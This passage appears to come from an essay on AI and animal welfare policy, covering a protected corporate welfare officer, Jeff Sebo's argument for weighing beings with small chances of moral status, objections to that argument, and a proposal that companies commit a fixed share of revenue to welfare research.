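European data protection law could be a model for making a welfare officer harder to silence. It requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer who reports to the highest level of management and cannot be dismissed or punished for doing the job. Companies could give a welfare officer similar protection by contract and let the officer publish disagreements. They could still overrule the officer, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

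The officer could also be wrong, and neglect models that matter morally or spend money on models that don't. Long and colleagues therefore want companies to consult experts and the public instead of leaving the decision to one employee.

### Building the capacity to care

Jeff Sebo argues more broadly in *The Moral Circle* that people should give at least some weight to any being with a realistic chance of mattering morally, which could include insects and AI systems. Small chances can add up when the numbers are large. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, each with a 1% chance of being a moral patient, and each would count for 1% as much as a person if it were one. Together they would deserve as much weight as 100 people.

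Sebo accepts that people may put themselves first for now, because they need to look after themselves before they can help others and often don't know what would help an insect or an AI system. But he thinks these limits give people a duty to learn more and build better institutions, so that they can care for more beings over time. Much of this work would be research, training and law, and it would not require anyone to treat every insect as a person.

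One objection is that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers could justify almost any sacrifice, even though nobody knows whether the right probability is 1% or one in a billion. Sebo's gradual approach reduces this danger because early research is cheap and could show that some of the beings don't matter.

Others object that humans who are hungry or sick now should come first. This is a strong argument against moving money from effective health programmes to speculative work on AI systems, but it is weaker when the money would otherwise pay for advertising or a slightly faster release. Some reforms also help several groups at once. For example, making farms less crowded can help animals and reduce the spread of disease to people.

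A company can always put off welfare research by saying it will have more capacity for it later. If its rivals grow as fast as it does, it may never feel rich enough to start. Committing a fixed share of revenue to welfare research could make that excuse harder to use. At 0.01% of the revenue Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic would spend $3.5 million a year, enough to employ perhaps ten researchers in a field that had only a few dozen people in early 2024. The company could still drop the commitment, but anyone who read its accounts could work out how much it had promised to spend.
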